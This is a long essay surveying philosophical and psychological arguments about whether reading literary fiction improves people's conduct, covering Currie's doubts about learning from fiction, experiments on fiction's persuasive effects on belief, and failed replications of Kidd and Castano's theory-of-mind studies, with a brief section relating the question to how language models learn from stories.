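# Skeptical Arguments Against Reading Fiction as a Route to Better Conduct

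## The claim that fiction improves its readers

The idea that reading fiction makes people behave better is very old, and so are doubts about it. Plato was critical of the effects stories have on an audience, while Aristotle was more favorable. Systematic argument on the question is fairly recent, as Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning from Fiction*, and experiments are newer still. Meanwhile, the idea has influenced teaching. In 1913 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore compiled a list of great books for lawyers, and by the 1990s American law schools had a "law and literature" movement, some of whose members hoped that novels would make lawyers and judges morally better as well as more able.

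Four writers have argued at length against the claim that fiction improves its readers: the philosopher Gregory Currie, the literary scholar Suzanne Keen, the psychologist Paul Bloom, and Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge. Each objects to a different part of it. The claim usually concerns literary fiction, meaning invented stories that readers value for their style and psychological complexity, such as *Middlemarch*, rather than thrillers or Aesop's fables.

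### What the defenders hold

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the fullest version of the claim in *Poetic Justice* (1995), which argues that just public discussion and a democratic society need the literary imagination. She writes that reading novels "develops moral capacities without which citizens will not succeed" in putting any moral or political theory into practice, however good the theory (quoted in Posner 1997, *Against Ethical Criticism*). *Law and Fancy*, a review of the book by the legal scholar Robin West (1997), lays out the reasoning behind that sentence. A reader of a realistic novel learns what another life is like from the inside. If the writing is good enough, she also starts to care about the characters, worrying about their plans and wanting things to turn out well for them. Caring about the lives of real people is a large part of morality, so reading a novel is practice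 for it. Nussbaum thinks realistic novels give better practice than films or history do.

Nussbaum takes an example from Dickens's *Hard Times*, in which a schoolteacher tells the girl Sissy Jupe that only twenty-five people in a town of a million starve to death in the streets, and asks what she thinks of that. Sissy answers that it must be just as hard on the ones who starved, however many others there were. Nussbaum thinks Sissy sees what the teacher misses, that the figure means nothing until someone grasps what a death by starvation is, and that emotion supplies that grasp. Emotion also keeps people's attention on the deaths as a problem they ought to solve, though Nussbaum acknowledges that it does not supply the remedy. She likewise argues that a judge who rules on a law against homosexual sodomy, or on a claim of sexual harassment, has to understand the effect on people whose lives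 she has probably never led, and that novels give her practice at this.

When Posner attacked this, Nussbaum replied in 1998 by stating the limits of her claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* quotes the reply. She was speaking of a narrow group of novels that she had chosen, and claimed no general power for "literature". She expected a good influence only with other things equal, and only if the reader was immersed in the book rather than reading it out of duty. (Psychologists call the degree of a reader's absorption transportation.) She also held that empathy was not enough to produce good action without an early education that had taught the child concern for others. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that her position survives Posner's objections fairly well, since she says only that such novels can improve people, not that they will. That is true,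 but her qualifications also make it hard to say what would count against the claim. A well-read scoundrel no longer does, because other things may not have been equal in his case.

The critic Wayne Booth made a different argument in *The Company We Keep* (1988), comparing authors to friends. A reader spends hours with an author, as with a friend, and friends influence us. Donley (1998), in an entry on the book, summarizes Booth's view that author and reader each bring a character to the meeting, and that reading changes the reader. Booth was most interested in the immediate effect on the kind of person a reader is while reading and the quality of the life she leads in the author's company. But he also thought that anyone who has read a great deal with real engagement knows that stories influence behavior.

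West herself made the claim most bluntly. In a 1993 book, she wrote that literature helps people understand others, sympathize with their pain and share their sorrow, and added, "It makes us more moral. It makes us better people." She was much less sure four years later, in her review of Nussbaum.

### The steps between a novel and a good deed

West's two sentences imply a sequence of events. If a man reads *Hard Times* and is better for it, at least six things must have happened.

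1. He learns something true, for instance about how mill workers lived, or he gains a skill, such as judging what people feel.
2. He feels for a character, say the weaver Stephen Blackpool.
3. The feeling carries over to real people, such as the staff of the warehouse across town.
4. It leads him to act. He gives money to their hardship fund.
5. The action is good: the money helps them and does no greater harm to anyone else.
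6. The change lasts, and he is still doing this sort of thing when he has forgotten most of the plot.

A claim that depends on six steps like these is more fragile than it looks. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, an invented and generous figure, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). A skeptic therefore doesn't need to refute every step. But fiction might also improve conduct in other ways. Someone might learn from a novel how a group of people live and treat them better as a result, without ever having wept over a character. An argument that weeping over characters doesn't improve conduct would not rule this out.

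Several of the steps also depend on terms that people often use interchangeably. Suppose a woman's colleague has just lost his job. If she feels some of his fear and shame herself, that is affective empathy, which is what Bloom means when he attacks "empathy". If she works out that he is worried about the rent and would rather not talk, that is mentalizing, also called theory of mind. She can do that without sharing his feelings, and so can someone who wants to exploit him. Empathic concern is concern for his welfare, which she can feel strongly while staying calm. Personal distress is discomfort at his trouble that centers on herself, and it might lead her to take lunch at another hour to avoid him. Prosocial behavior is observable action for his benefit, such as lending him money or recommending him to another firm.

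Narrative empathy is a reader's empathy with a story's characters, as when the reader's stomach turns over at Blackpool's fall down a mine shaft. Keen (2013), in *Narrative Empathy*, distinguishes this feeling with someone from empathic concern, which is feeling for them and may not follow. Readers also suffer personal distress, which they can easily escape by putting the book down.

### Where each skeptic objects

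Currie asks whether readers of fiction gain knowledge or a sharper skill, or only the impression of having done so. He accepts that people learn something from novels, at least what happens in them. Currie and colleagues question the easy-going optimism that the right sort of fiction obviously yields valuable knowledge of the world and the people in it. That claim is broad, because learning includes more than facts. The philosopher Noël Carroll, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of traffic in Mumbai. A reader can learn the bare fact that the roads are overcrowded, or can get from a detailed description some sense of what the crowding is like. Carroll adds that reading may train perception, imagination and moral reflection. Evidence that novels are poor sources of fact would not rule out these other kinds of learning.

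The four pay too little attention to whether feeling for characters carries over to real people, and West's review is useful here. One summer she read a novel in which a boy drowns in the Chesapeake Bay, and a newspaper report of two real children who drowned there when a gust of wind overcame their uncle's canoe. The novel brought tears to her eyes, but the report left her crying inconsolably in her back yard. West could not believe that novels had trained her to react this way to the report. She thought it more likely that both stories moved her for the same older reasons: she had young children, she was frightened of large bodies of water, and she had known love and care as a child. One reader's introspection proves little, and West claims only that a link between reading and sympathy needs to be shown. But the difficulty she raises is real. If people who feel strongly for characters also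 feel strongly for their neighbours, a warm temperament would explain both, and the novels might have contributed nothing.

Keen accepts that readers feel for characters, often intensely, but argues that this empathy has rarely been shown to lead to altruism. Bloom accepts that empathy moves people to act but denies that it is a good guide to what they should do, because it favours some sufferers over others. West had raised a similar worry about Nussbaum's argument, that sympathy for one person described in detail may blind a reader to the claims of many others who are not described at all.

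Posner is harder to place on the list. He grants that literature can help people understand lives unlike their own, and even that it lets them feel something like what a failing king feels. But he rejects the assumption behind the whole sequence, that a person who understands others will treat them well, and remarks that demagogues understand people all too well.

None of the four has focused on the last step, though it may be the least secure. According to Currie and colleagues, much of the research tests people immediately after they read a short passage of fiction, whereas the traditional claim is about the benefits of long and varied reading. Studying those benefits would take decades.

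### Three questions about effects

Arguments about fiction and conduct often go wrong because people are answering different questions. One question is whether fiction affects behavior at all, and almost everyone, including Posner, agrees that it does. He cites Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which people credit with bringing about federal regulation of food processing, and *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, whose effect on the abolitionist cause few doubt.

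Famous cases of novels that improved their readers cannot show that fiction's effect is good on balance, since nobody compiles a matching list of novels that left readers a little more contemptuous of Jews or of the poor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar imbalance in the literature on ethical criticism, the practice of judging or using literature by its moral content or its moral effect on readers (Booth's complaint about the misogyny in Rabelais is an example). Defenders of the practice often argue that good books improve people, but they mostly avoid arguing that bad books corrupt them, partly because that is harder to prove and partly because it seems to invite censorship. These are understandable reasons for avoiding the claim, but they are not evidence against it. If fiction is powerful enough to improve readers, it ought to be powerful enough to corrupt them.

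Another objection compares fiction with other ways of learning about people. A teacher with a free hour a week could spend it on a novel, but also on history, a documentary or a visit to a care home. Posner sees no evidence or theoretical reason to think that literature is a more direct way to learn about people than history, science or simply dealing with them. Nussbaum needs to answer this objection because her claim is partly comparative. She ranks the realistic novel above film and history as practice in sympathy, and her article on literature and ethical theory describes a view on which readers could not understand moral perception and emotion nearly as well without certain literary works. An experiment comparing novel readers with people who read nothing would not test that ranking.

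### Effects on readers and literary value

Posner's essay argues that immersion in literature does not make people better citizens or better people. Only this thesis is about literature's effects. His other two are that a work's moral outlook does not count for or against it as literature, and that its author's morals do not either. Philosophers call this separation of aesthetic from moral value autonomism. Its opponents hold that moral flaws can be artistic flaws. Berys Gaut, for example, argues that a work is aesthetically worse to the extent that it displays ethically reprehensible attitudes.

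This second dispute is independent of the first, and Gaut says that his view does not imply that good art improves people. A critic might think that the glorification of Hitler spoils *Triumph of the Will*, Leni Riefenstahl's film about the Nazi regime, as a film, even if it never won Hitler any supporters. Conversely, *Uncle Tom's Cabin* moved a great many readers, but Posner thinks that it has not survived as literature. So a reader can share Posner's aestheticism and still believe that novels make people kinder, or reject it and still accept everything he says about conduct.

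### Why the question arises for language models

Large language models learn from text, and a good deal of that text is fiction. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeats this across a very large body of writing. To predict what a jealous husband or a loyal servant will do next, a model has to pick up regularities in how such characters behave. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as several thousand conversations in which an assistant answers honestly. A close parallel to the old question about readers is whether training on stories about good or bad conduct changes how the model behaves when it answers a user or carries out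 a task. The steps about learning, action and lasting change have counterparts in a model, though the steps about feeling may not. Researchers can study those counterparts more easily than they can study human readers, because they can train two copies of the same model that differ only in the stories they learned from.

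## Currie's doubts that readers learn from fiction

On most accounts, a novel improves readers only if they first learn something from it. Currie argues at length for caution about whether they do in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). He was more hopeful in *The Moral Psychology of Fiction* (1996), where he argued that a novel can lead a reader to imagine situations she has never faced, and so teach her how a change in her values would affect her own life and the lives of people she cares about. He was willing to call this moral knowledge. Even then he warned that people often cannot tell whether they have imagined something adequately, and may mistake errors for knowledge. He gave that worry far more weight in *Cracks in the glass*, an essay he wrote partly to correct his earlier views, and then in *Imagining and Knowing*.

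### From imagining to believing

Currie starts from the difference between telling someone that it is raining and inviting her to imagine that it is. Writers of fiction, on his account, mainly do the second. Peter Lamarque, in a review of *Imagining and Knowing*, explains how much Currie builds on this difference. A woman who believes that her neighbor is unhappy is right only if the neighbor is unhappy. But if she imagines that Anna Karenina is unhappy, she is right as long as Tolstoy's novel represents Anna that way, and no further fact could prove her wrong. Currie treats wishes and feelings similarly. He calls the reader's wish that Anna be happy an "i-desire", the imaginative counterpart of a desire. He calls her feeling for Anna "quasi-pity", which is appropriate if the novel represents Anna as pitiable.

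His argument about learning then goes roughly like this:

1. What makes it correct to imagine something while reading a novel is that the story represents it so.
2. A story can represent something as so whether or not the world is like that.
3. A reader who goes from the story to a belief about the world therefore needs some reason to trust that move.
4. For the psychological and moral lessons that people most prize in fiction, nobody has supplied a good reason.
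5. So people who are confident that they have learned such lessons are more confident than they should be.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that nobody learns anything from novels. A reader might learn a true and important lesson from *Anna Karenina* and still have no good grounds for thinking she had. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step.

Currie thinks that readers often have a reason to trust a novel's background facts. Manuel García-Carpintero, in a *Book Symposium* on Currie's work, quotes his explanation that readers expect an author's departures from the truth to serve the story. If a realist novelist moves a street to the wrong side of the city without any benefit to the plot, she has made a mistake. Readers who know this convention can usually trust her geography, though relying on it sometimes misleads them. García-Carpintero gives the example of Pedro Almodóvar's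 film *All About My Mother*, which could give an incautious viewer the wrong idea of where in Barcelona a handsome flat is.

Readers may also be unsure whether a sentence in a work of fiction makes a claim about the world. Currie, replying to García-Carpintero, imagines a novel in which Giulia comes out of Milan's "oppressively magnificent cathedral". The phrase may express the novelist's opinion of the building, or it may convey Giulia's. If the opinion is Giulia's, a reader who adopts it has learned something only about her.

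### Anne Boleyn and Maggie Verver

Currie applies a standard that many philosophers accept in the theory of knowledge, that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it comes from a reliable process, one that is right by more than accident. If someone believes a horoscope's prediction that she will meet an old friend on Tuesday, and the prediction comes true, she still didn't know it beforehand, because horoscopes are right only by luck.

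Currie and colleagues apply this test to Hilary Mantel's novels about Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's minister. A reader who learns from *Bring Up the Bodies* that Anne Boleyn was executed for treason has formed that belief reasonably, because historical novels normally keep to the major known events and Mantel said that she tracked the record closely. The same reader might also come to believe that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel makes her. That belief is much less justified, because the historical evidence about Boleyn's character is equivocal and Mantel claimed the right to speculate about motives. Even if the portrait is accurate, the reader who believes it is right only by luck.

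Readers of Mantel can consult historians to find out which parts to trust, but Henry James's *The Golden Bowl* is a harder case. Adam Verver needs to let his grown daughter Maggie have her freedom, and he manages it after he pictures her as a sea creature floating in warm, bright water, safe among dangers. Nussbaum considers this picture a moral achievement in itself, and thinks it is what makes Verver's later words and actions right. In *Cracks in the glass*, Currie asks why anyone should think that picturing your daughter like this is a good way to meet your obligations to her. Readers cannot find out from the novel, because James decided both what Verver pictured and what came of it. Currie thinks the passage gives readers an illusion of insight because they mistake its emotional power for truth.

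Currie compares Henry James to a ski instructor who teaches from an animated cartoon. Unlike a slowed-down film of a champion, a cartoon shows only what the animator thinks champions do, or perhaps what would look good. However graceful the skier is, a pupil ought to ask how the animator knew where to put the poles. Currie accepts everyday psychology, such as our knowing well enough what a man is doing when he walks away from a car carrying a petrol can. But he claims that great novelists are in no better position than anyone else to understand the subtlest and least visible parts of mental life, where James's admirers find him most instructive.

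That test may seem too strict, since few people could pass it when advising a friend about her marriage. Currie and colleagues acknowledge a similar point, that ordinary attempts to change people's moral outlook are also full of rhetoric, and that a reader can at least put a novel down and think. But this defense gives James no more authority than any other intelligent person with opinions about families. Nussbaum needs a stronger one, because she thinks that certain novels teach things about moral life that other kinds of writing can hardly convey.

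### Skills, experiences and understanding

People hope to get much from fiction besides factual beliefs, and Currie considers these other possible benefits one at a time. For each, as Lamarque says, he asks what evidence shows that readers have learned something.

Mentalizing is the skill that comes up most often. A reader who has spent weeks following what Dorothea and Casaubon misunderstand about each other in *Middlemarch* might be expected to follow such misunderstandings better in real marriages. Currie worries that the novel makes this too easy. George Eliot's narrator tells the reader what Dorothea is thinking, and the narrator is right. Nobody narrates the thoughts of a colleague, who may not be clear about them himself. Currie writes that fictions give us "an easily won certainty about mental events" that ordinary life never could, and that this may make readers unrealistically confident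 about understanding other people. If so, a keen reader could become worse at dealing with people, because she would check her guesses less often. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by asking heavy readers and non-readers to judge what real people are feeling and to say how sure they are, then comparing how far each group's confidence exceeds its accuracy.

Fiction might also teach readers what an experience is like, such as being in prison or being enslaved. A novel may leave a reader with a vivid sense of a prison cell, but Currie sees no evidence about how closely what the reader imagines resembles what prisoners feel. Even if she later went to prison and found it just as she had imagined, Currie and colleagues would still ask whether this was luck, and whether she remembered what she had imagined accurately enough to compare.

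Rafe McGregor (2020), also reviewing *Imagining and Knowing*, has the sensible answer that we can ask a reader who experienced what a novel describes. A veteran of the fighting on Guadalcanal could read James Jones's *The Thin Red Line* and say whether it was like that. His approval would be good evidence that Jones described the fighting well, and a reader without such help has much less to go on. His approval would not quite establish that a civilian who reads the same pages imagines the right thing, because she lacks the memories he brings to the description. Still, the example shows that it is possible to get evidence on the question.

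Understanding is harder to define, and Currie is unsure how it relates to other kinds of knowledge. Someone who understands why a marriage failed, rather than just knowing that it did, can say what would have had to be different for it to last. Novels seem well suited to teaching this because they follow causes over many years. However, a reader who can say what would have saved Dorothea's marriage has understood Eliot's characters, but that doesn't tell her whether real marriages fail for such reasons.

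### Novels as thought experiments

Scientists and philosophers also reason about things that never happened. Schrödinger's cat is imaginary, and so is Philippa Foot's runaway trolley, which will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one. If invented cases can give people reasons to believe something, perhaps novels can too.

Currie and colleagues accept that an imaginary case can be informative. People who want to know how a plan might go wrong can't wait until it does, so they imagine a sequence of events that follows the plan and ends badly. The film *Fail Safe* (1964) presents such a sequence for American nuclear weapons, in which an accidental attack on the Soviet Union happens despite the controls in place. If the film had represented the controls fairly, viewers would have had some reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had supposed. But it is widely agreed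 that the film got the procedures wrong, and viewers could not have discovered this by watching it.

Currie objects that novels lack what makes a thought experiment work. A good thought experiment states a single problem precisely, leaves out everything irrelevant, and requires only a brief effort of imagination. A great novel has subplots, surprises, dozens of vivid characters, and a style that affects how readers see all of it, and they have to keep imagining it for days or weeks. By the end, they can hardly tell whether they have responded to the moral problem or to the prose.

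A defender of fiction might reply that this argument seems right about precision but less clearly right about reliability. Philosophers have grown suspicious of thought experiments, partly because these ask people to extend their judgment from ordinary cases to bizarre ones. A realist novel about a marriage does not have that fault. Its detail may distract readers, but some of it may also be what a person would need to know before judging a real marriage.

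### Pretending to learn

Currie suggests that many readers feel they have learned a lot from fiction, even if they have learned little, because they pretend to learn from it. Someone who reads *Anna Karenina* already pretends, in a sense, that she is finding out about a real woman from someone who knows the story. On Currie's account, she also pretends to be learning about love and marriage in general. Because people slip in and out of pretending without noticing, she later reports that the book taught her a great deal. He thinks she is sincere but has misdescribed her own state of mind.

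Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2020), in another review of *Imagining and Knowing*, calls this the weakest argument in the book. Readers do not believe that they are pretending to learn, and he finds nothing in Currie's account that would mean they are. Learning something during a pretense does not make the learning pretend either. A child who learns to give change while playing shop can really give change afterwards.

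Jonathan Gilmore (2022), in a commentary on Currie and the philosopher Catharine Abell, takes more seriously the idea that the lessons of fiction are pretend, and finds an awkward consequence. A reader who only seems to learn could be worse off than someone who never opened the book, just as someone who wrongly believes a medicine works is worse off than someone who doesn't know whether it does. But if fiction's good lessons are pretend, its bad lessons should be too. A reader who seems to absorb a novel's contempt for some group may only be imagining that she shares it. Currie complains that people demand evidence for claims that fiction does harm but not for claims that it does good, yet his own theory would give him a reason to discount some of the evidence of harm.

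### What readers come to believe

Experiments show that at least some of what readers take from stories is not pretense. Several used *The Kidnapping*, a story that Appel and Richter (2007) describe in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*. In the story, a radical group takes a student named Brad prisoner, but it turns out that his parents and friends staged the kidnapping. The characters make remarks about the real world, half of them true and half false. One of the false ones is that brushing your teeth is bad for your gums. In 1991 the psychologists Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice found that people who had read the story took longer to judge a statement if the story had contained a false version of it. A slower answer does not establish a false belief, but later studies found that such stories also changed which statements people agreed with.

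Knowing that a story is invented may not protect readers from accepting its false claims. According to Currie and colleagues, Prentice and Gerrig reported in 1999 that people who thought a story was fiction were more likely to accept claims such as "mental illness is contagious" than people who thought it was nonfiction. Perhaps those who thought it was fiction saw no need to be on guard.

Appel and Richter wanted to know whether fiction's effects on readers' beliefs last. General theories of persuasion predicted that they would fade, because readers absorbed in a plot don't stop to think about the claims in it, and unexamined beliefs tend to be unstable. Theories specific to fiction predicted the opposite. A reader at first remembers that a claim came from a story, which is a reason to discount it, but she may forget the source sooner than the claim. Appel and Richter had 81 people read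 either a story containing true and false assertions or a control story, and tested them either immediately or two weeks later. The false assertions had a large effect right away and a larger one after two weeks. Readers were also less certain of their beliefs immediately after reading, but their certainty was back to normal two weeks later, apparently because they no longer treated the false information as something they had recently read in a story.

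Warning readers about errors does not help much either. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio studied students who read stories containing errors about fairly well-known facts, such as the claim that St. Petersburg is the capital of Russia. In the first experiment, students who were told to expect errors relied on the stories as much as those who were not. In the second, everyone received the warning, and some read stories written for twelve-year-olds, which should have left them more attention for catching mistakes, but they relied on the stories just as much as the others did. Readers relied on the stories less only in the third experiment, when they had to look for errors after every sentence. Even then, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the research, they later repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed.

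The second of these experiments counts against one of Currie's own arguments. In *Cracks in the glass* he suggests that people guard against false information only when it seems worth the effort, and that the difficult style of great literature distracts them and lowers their guard further. He cites an experiment by Daniel Gilbert in which people read about a crime and recommended a prison term. Some details that made the crime seem worse were printed in red, which readers knew meant they were false. Readers who also had to search for digits, and so could not concentrate, tended to recommend longer terms than people who had never seen the false details. If difficult prose distracts readers in the same way, simpler stories should mislead them less. Marsh and Fazio found no such difference, as Currie and colleagues acknowledge in a note. Their stories were much easier to read than late Henry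 James, but Currie has no experiment on prose that difficult.

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied absorption instead. They defined transportation as mental imagery, feeling and focused attention combined, and devised a scale to measure it. In their first experiment, with 97 participants, the more absorbed readers held more beliefs that fitted the story and thought better of its protagonists. Whether people took the story for fact or fiction made very little difference, which is in tension with the 1999 result. Currie and colleagues doubt that these readers had changed their beliefs in the ordinary sense. Someone who has just read an upsetting story may agree that the world is dangerous because she is upset, and the feeling may pass within hours. This is a fair objection to a test given straight after reading, but it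 is much less persuasive against Appel and Richter, whose readers were still getting facts wrong two weeks later.

These results give the reliability argument some of the support it needs, though they do not show that novels usually mislead people. Suppose that a reader accepts a story's claims at the same rate whether they are true or false. Then the proportion of truths among her new beliefs will equal the proportion among the claims. In *The Kidnapping*, that proportion is half, because the experimenters designed it that way. In a carefully researched historical novel it might be, say, 95%, and she would learn a good deal of history. The experiments suggest that readers do little to sort true claims from false ones, so the accuracy of their new beliefs depends almost entirely on how much the author got right. A reader can look up the date of a battle, but she usually can't check whether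 a novel is right about what goes on in the mind of a father letting go of his daughter.

### Replies

Lamarque sympathizes with Currie's caution but thinks the book's assumptions favor its skeptical conclusion. Currie presents his doubts as a matter of missing evidence, but before asking for evidence he separates imagining from belief, and imaginary feelings from real ones, so thoroughly that learning from fiction looks unlikely whatever psychologists find. For example, some people read Aristotle's account of tragedy as saying that audiences come to understand pity and fear better by feeling them in the theater. Lamarque asks why anyone would need training in quasi-pity, if that is all audiences feel there.

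The charge is fair, but its force is limited. Gilmore's examples show that practice on an imitation can improve the real thing. Engineers learn about aeroplanes from models in wind tunnels, and people can improve a golf swing by pretending to hit a ball. So even if Currie is right about quasi-pity, feeling it may or may not make anyone better at pity. The argument about Anne Boleyn, moreover, does not depend on his theory of the emotions, because a reader who feels real hatred for Mantel's Boleyn is still no better informed about the historical one.

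Paloma Atencia-Linares, in the same *Book Symposium*, thinks that Currie blames imagination for problems that come from the habits of fiction writers. Currie replies that imagination also leads people into error in its own ways. Atencia-Linares also doubts his rule that a feeling about a fiction is appropriate if it fits what the story represents, whatever the facts are. She tests the rule on Errol Morris's documentary *The Thin Blue Line*, which re-enacts a murder in several versions to show how the accounts of witnesses, suspects and police differ. Viewers have to imagine these scenes, some of which may never have happened. Yet the scenes helped to show that Randall Adams was probably serving a life sentence for a killing he did not commit, and lawyers used them in court. Atencia-Linares thinks that a viewer who had disliked Adams could reasonably change her feelings because of the scenes,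 so here the feelings do depend on evidence. The film also suggests, in a way Currie could accept, that imagined scenes can teach when their maker is accountable for the truth, as novelists seldom are.

The literary scholar Brian Boyd, in his review essay *Learning from Fiction?*, denies that science works the way Currie assumes. He says scientists make bold guesses that often overturn what their colleagues thought secure, and later guesses may overturn these too. Fiction has no peer review, but Boyd thinks it is tested by audiences with highly developed intuitions about people, by expert critics, and by other storytellers who respond to it, as Joyce responded to Homer. Boyd is right that science needs imagination, but a physicist's guess is accepted because it survives observation, whereas the tests he lists seem to be mostly tests of whether a story is convincing. Lamarque's account of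 criticism supports this point. A critic can admire one work on the theme that hope springs eternal and another on the theme that hopelessness prevails, without feeling any need to find out which is true. Audiences may do better with simple matters, since they would probably notice if a mother in a realist novel felt nothing at the death of her child, but they are less likely to catch a mistake about the effects of sea-creature imagery.

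Eileen John (2021), reviewing the book in *Mind*, calls it bracing and salutary, but agrees with only some of it and strongly disagrees with other parts. She separates two things Currie says. He complains that philosophers who claim fiction improves the mind typically fail to take account of the best experimental psychology, and he doubts how far fictions are ever reliable sources of such improvement. Someone can fully accept the complaint about method and still reject the doubt, because a claim with poor evidence behind it may be true.

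Evidence may also be harder to get than Currie allows. In the *Book Symposium*, Elisabeth Schellekens argues that people learn from a lifetime of reading, in which each book builds on others and on the reader's own experience. Asking what someone learned from *Anna Karenina* may be like asking what she learned in 1998. Currie agrees that this is plausible, but points out that doctors know a good deal about people who smoke a few cigarettes a day, even though they cannot measure the harm of one. He adds that reading might be more like eating, which sustains people without making them healthier every year. McGregor is more pessimistic about measurement. If a novel's effects take time to appear, researchers have to wait for them, and meanwhile other things happen to the reader, so researchers can measure negligible effects accurately but substantial ones only badly. The comparison with smoking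 does not fully answer this problem, because doctors know what a tumor is, while nobody has an equally clear test for moral insight. This should make everyone less confident, including teachers who tell their students that novels will make them wiser.

The most promising reply about conduct may be one that Currie and colleagues set out themselves. The lesson of *The Third Man* is a platitude, that we shouldn't support our friends when they do evil things. Everyone knows this already, but people forget it when the friend is charming and the evil is out of sight. A film that brings it vividly to mind could connect a belief they already hold to what they do. This reply avoids the reliability argument almost completely, since viewers don't rely on the filmmaker for the truth of the lesson. It still needs evidence that people who see the film behave differently toward their friends. A vivid story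 could also just as well stir someone to act on a false belief he already held, such as that foreigners are dangerous.

### What Currie concedes

In his introduction to the *Book Symposium*, Currie says he does not deny that fiction can give people reasonable beliefs, sometimes knowledge, and even skills and enhanced capacities. He disputes the more ambitious claims. The 2024 chapter he wrote with colleagues concedes more in a few places. They point out that a belief can improve without becoming knowledge, as when someone who thought the earth was flat comes to think it is a perfect sphere, and that holding fiction to a higher standard than other sources would be unfair. They also cite evidence that stories have made readers less prejudiced against outsiders, although they note reasons to think fiction can increase bias too.

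In *Art and civic values* (2024), Currie reports that a meta-analysis he co-wrote found small cognitive benefits from reading fiction. He argues that imagination evolved for planning and draws on the abilities people use to deal with the real world. He now sees nothing incoherent in the idea that imagined events could guide thought and action well. His view differs from that of Lamarque, who was troubled by the gulf between imagining and believing.

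An earlier concession in *Cracks in the glass* may matter more for the question of conduct. Currie limits his argument to high-end fiction, which explores the fine detail of moral thought. Cruder stories about slavery or persecution often work by getting the audience to recognize that the victims are people and to respond to their obvious suffering, and nobody needs a correct theory of the mind for that. He allows that simple moral tales may also help children. His doubts therefore apply most strongly to Henry James and much less to Harriet Beecher Stowe, whose readers did not have to learn anything subtle to be horrified by slavery.

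## What experiments find about reading and social understanding

Psychologists have tested social understanding more than any other benefit that Currie doubts. The best-known tests are five experiments that David Kidd and Emanuele Castano published in *Science* in 2013 (reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading*). They reported that people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction did better at mentalizing, or inferring what others think and feel, than people who had read popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing.

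### Five experiments with short texts

Kidd and Castano argued that literary fiction exercises mentalizing because its characters are hard to understand, so a reader has to work out what they want, much as she would with a new colleague. They argued that popular fiction has more predictable characters, who mostly confirm what she already expects of people.

In the first experiment, 86 people each read one of six short texts. Three were stories by Don DeLillo, Lydia Davis and Anton Chekhov, and three were articles from *Smithsonian* magazine about the potato, bamboo and the most common bird in the world. The other four experiments compared literary with popular fiction. One used extracts from finalists for the National Book Award and from bestsellers such as *Gone Girl*. The last and largest, with 356 people, used prize-winning stories, including one by Alice Munro, and genre stories by writers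 such as Dashiell Hammett. Another group in that experiment read nothing.

In four of the five experiments, the main measure was the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. It has 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes, each with four words to choose from. *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction* (van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces one photograph, for which the choices are irritated, comforting, bored and playful, and the right answer is playful. The score is the number of right answers. In the largest experiment, after statistical adjustments, readers of literary fiction scored 1.25 points higher than readers of popular fiction. Results on other tests were less consistent. Two of the experiments included a test about characters' false beliefs, and reading made no difference to the scores, perhaps because nearly everyone did well.

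In the largest experiment, readers who were more absorbed in their story also did no better on the tests. This fits poorly with Nussbaum's view that only immersed readers are influenced for the good, although she was thinking of long novels.

Naming the emotion in a still photograph is a small part of understanding someone. It also partly tests vocabulary, since a person who is unsure what "despondent" means may miss the answer even if she reads faces well. Van Kuijk and colleagues point out that literary prose might encourage people to focus more on words, which would raise their scores without improving their understanding of other people.

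They also doubted the numbers. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. If an effect is real, and the experiments are big enough to have a reasonable chance of finding it, most significant results should pass this threshold easily. Kidd and Castano's comparisons of literary with popular fiction mostly passed it narrowly or just missed it. Van Kuijk and colleagues analyzed those results together and concluded that the evidence was weak.

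### Attempts to repeat the result

*Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero et al., 2016) reports work by three independent research groups, which randomly assigned 792 people to read literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. The literary readers did not score significantly higher than any other group on the eye test. People who recognized more authors' names on a checklist, a measure of lifetime reading, did score higher, whichever group they were in.

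Kidd and Castano objected that Panero and colleagues had included people who did not read the texts, that the random assignment had failed, and that some participants had never taken the author checklist. Panero and colleagues replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves theory of mind* (2017) that even Kidd and Castano's preferred reanalysis of the data did not reproduce their original pattern. According to van Kuijk and colleagues, readers of literary fiction did score significantly higher than readers of popular fiction in the reanalysis. Both can be true, because the original pattern also included an advantage for literary fiction over nonfiction and over reading nothing.

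Van Kuijk and colleagues showed how much the result can depend on whom researchers exclude. They repeated Kidd and Castano's largest experiment without the group who read nothing, and left out anyone who averaged less than 30 seconds per page. Among the 393 people they kept, the advantage for literary fiction was even bigger than in the original, at 1.46 points. In an earlier Dutch article, some of the same researchers had analyzed the same data under slightly different rules, mainly by leaving out anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any single page. Under those rules the advantage disappeared. Van Kuijk and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter rule is arguably better, since people who skim a page have not done what the experimenters asked.

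Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, avoided most of this dispute by agreeing on nearly all the exclusion rules with Kidd and Castano. They repeated the first of the five experiments, on literary fiction and nonfiction, with 714 people and did not reproduce the original result. Kidd and Castano (2019), in *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind*, then ran three more experiments, registering their plans in advance. One succeeded, and they described the other two as uninformative failures, meaning that the results were too imprecise to count against the original finding. They also measured how much weight readers gave to a person's intentions when making moral judgments. That weight shifted in the direction they expected in one experiment, did not change significantly in another, and shifted in the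 opposite direction in the third.

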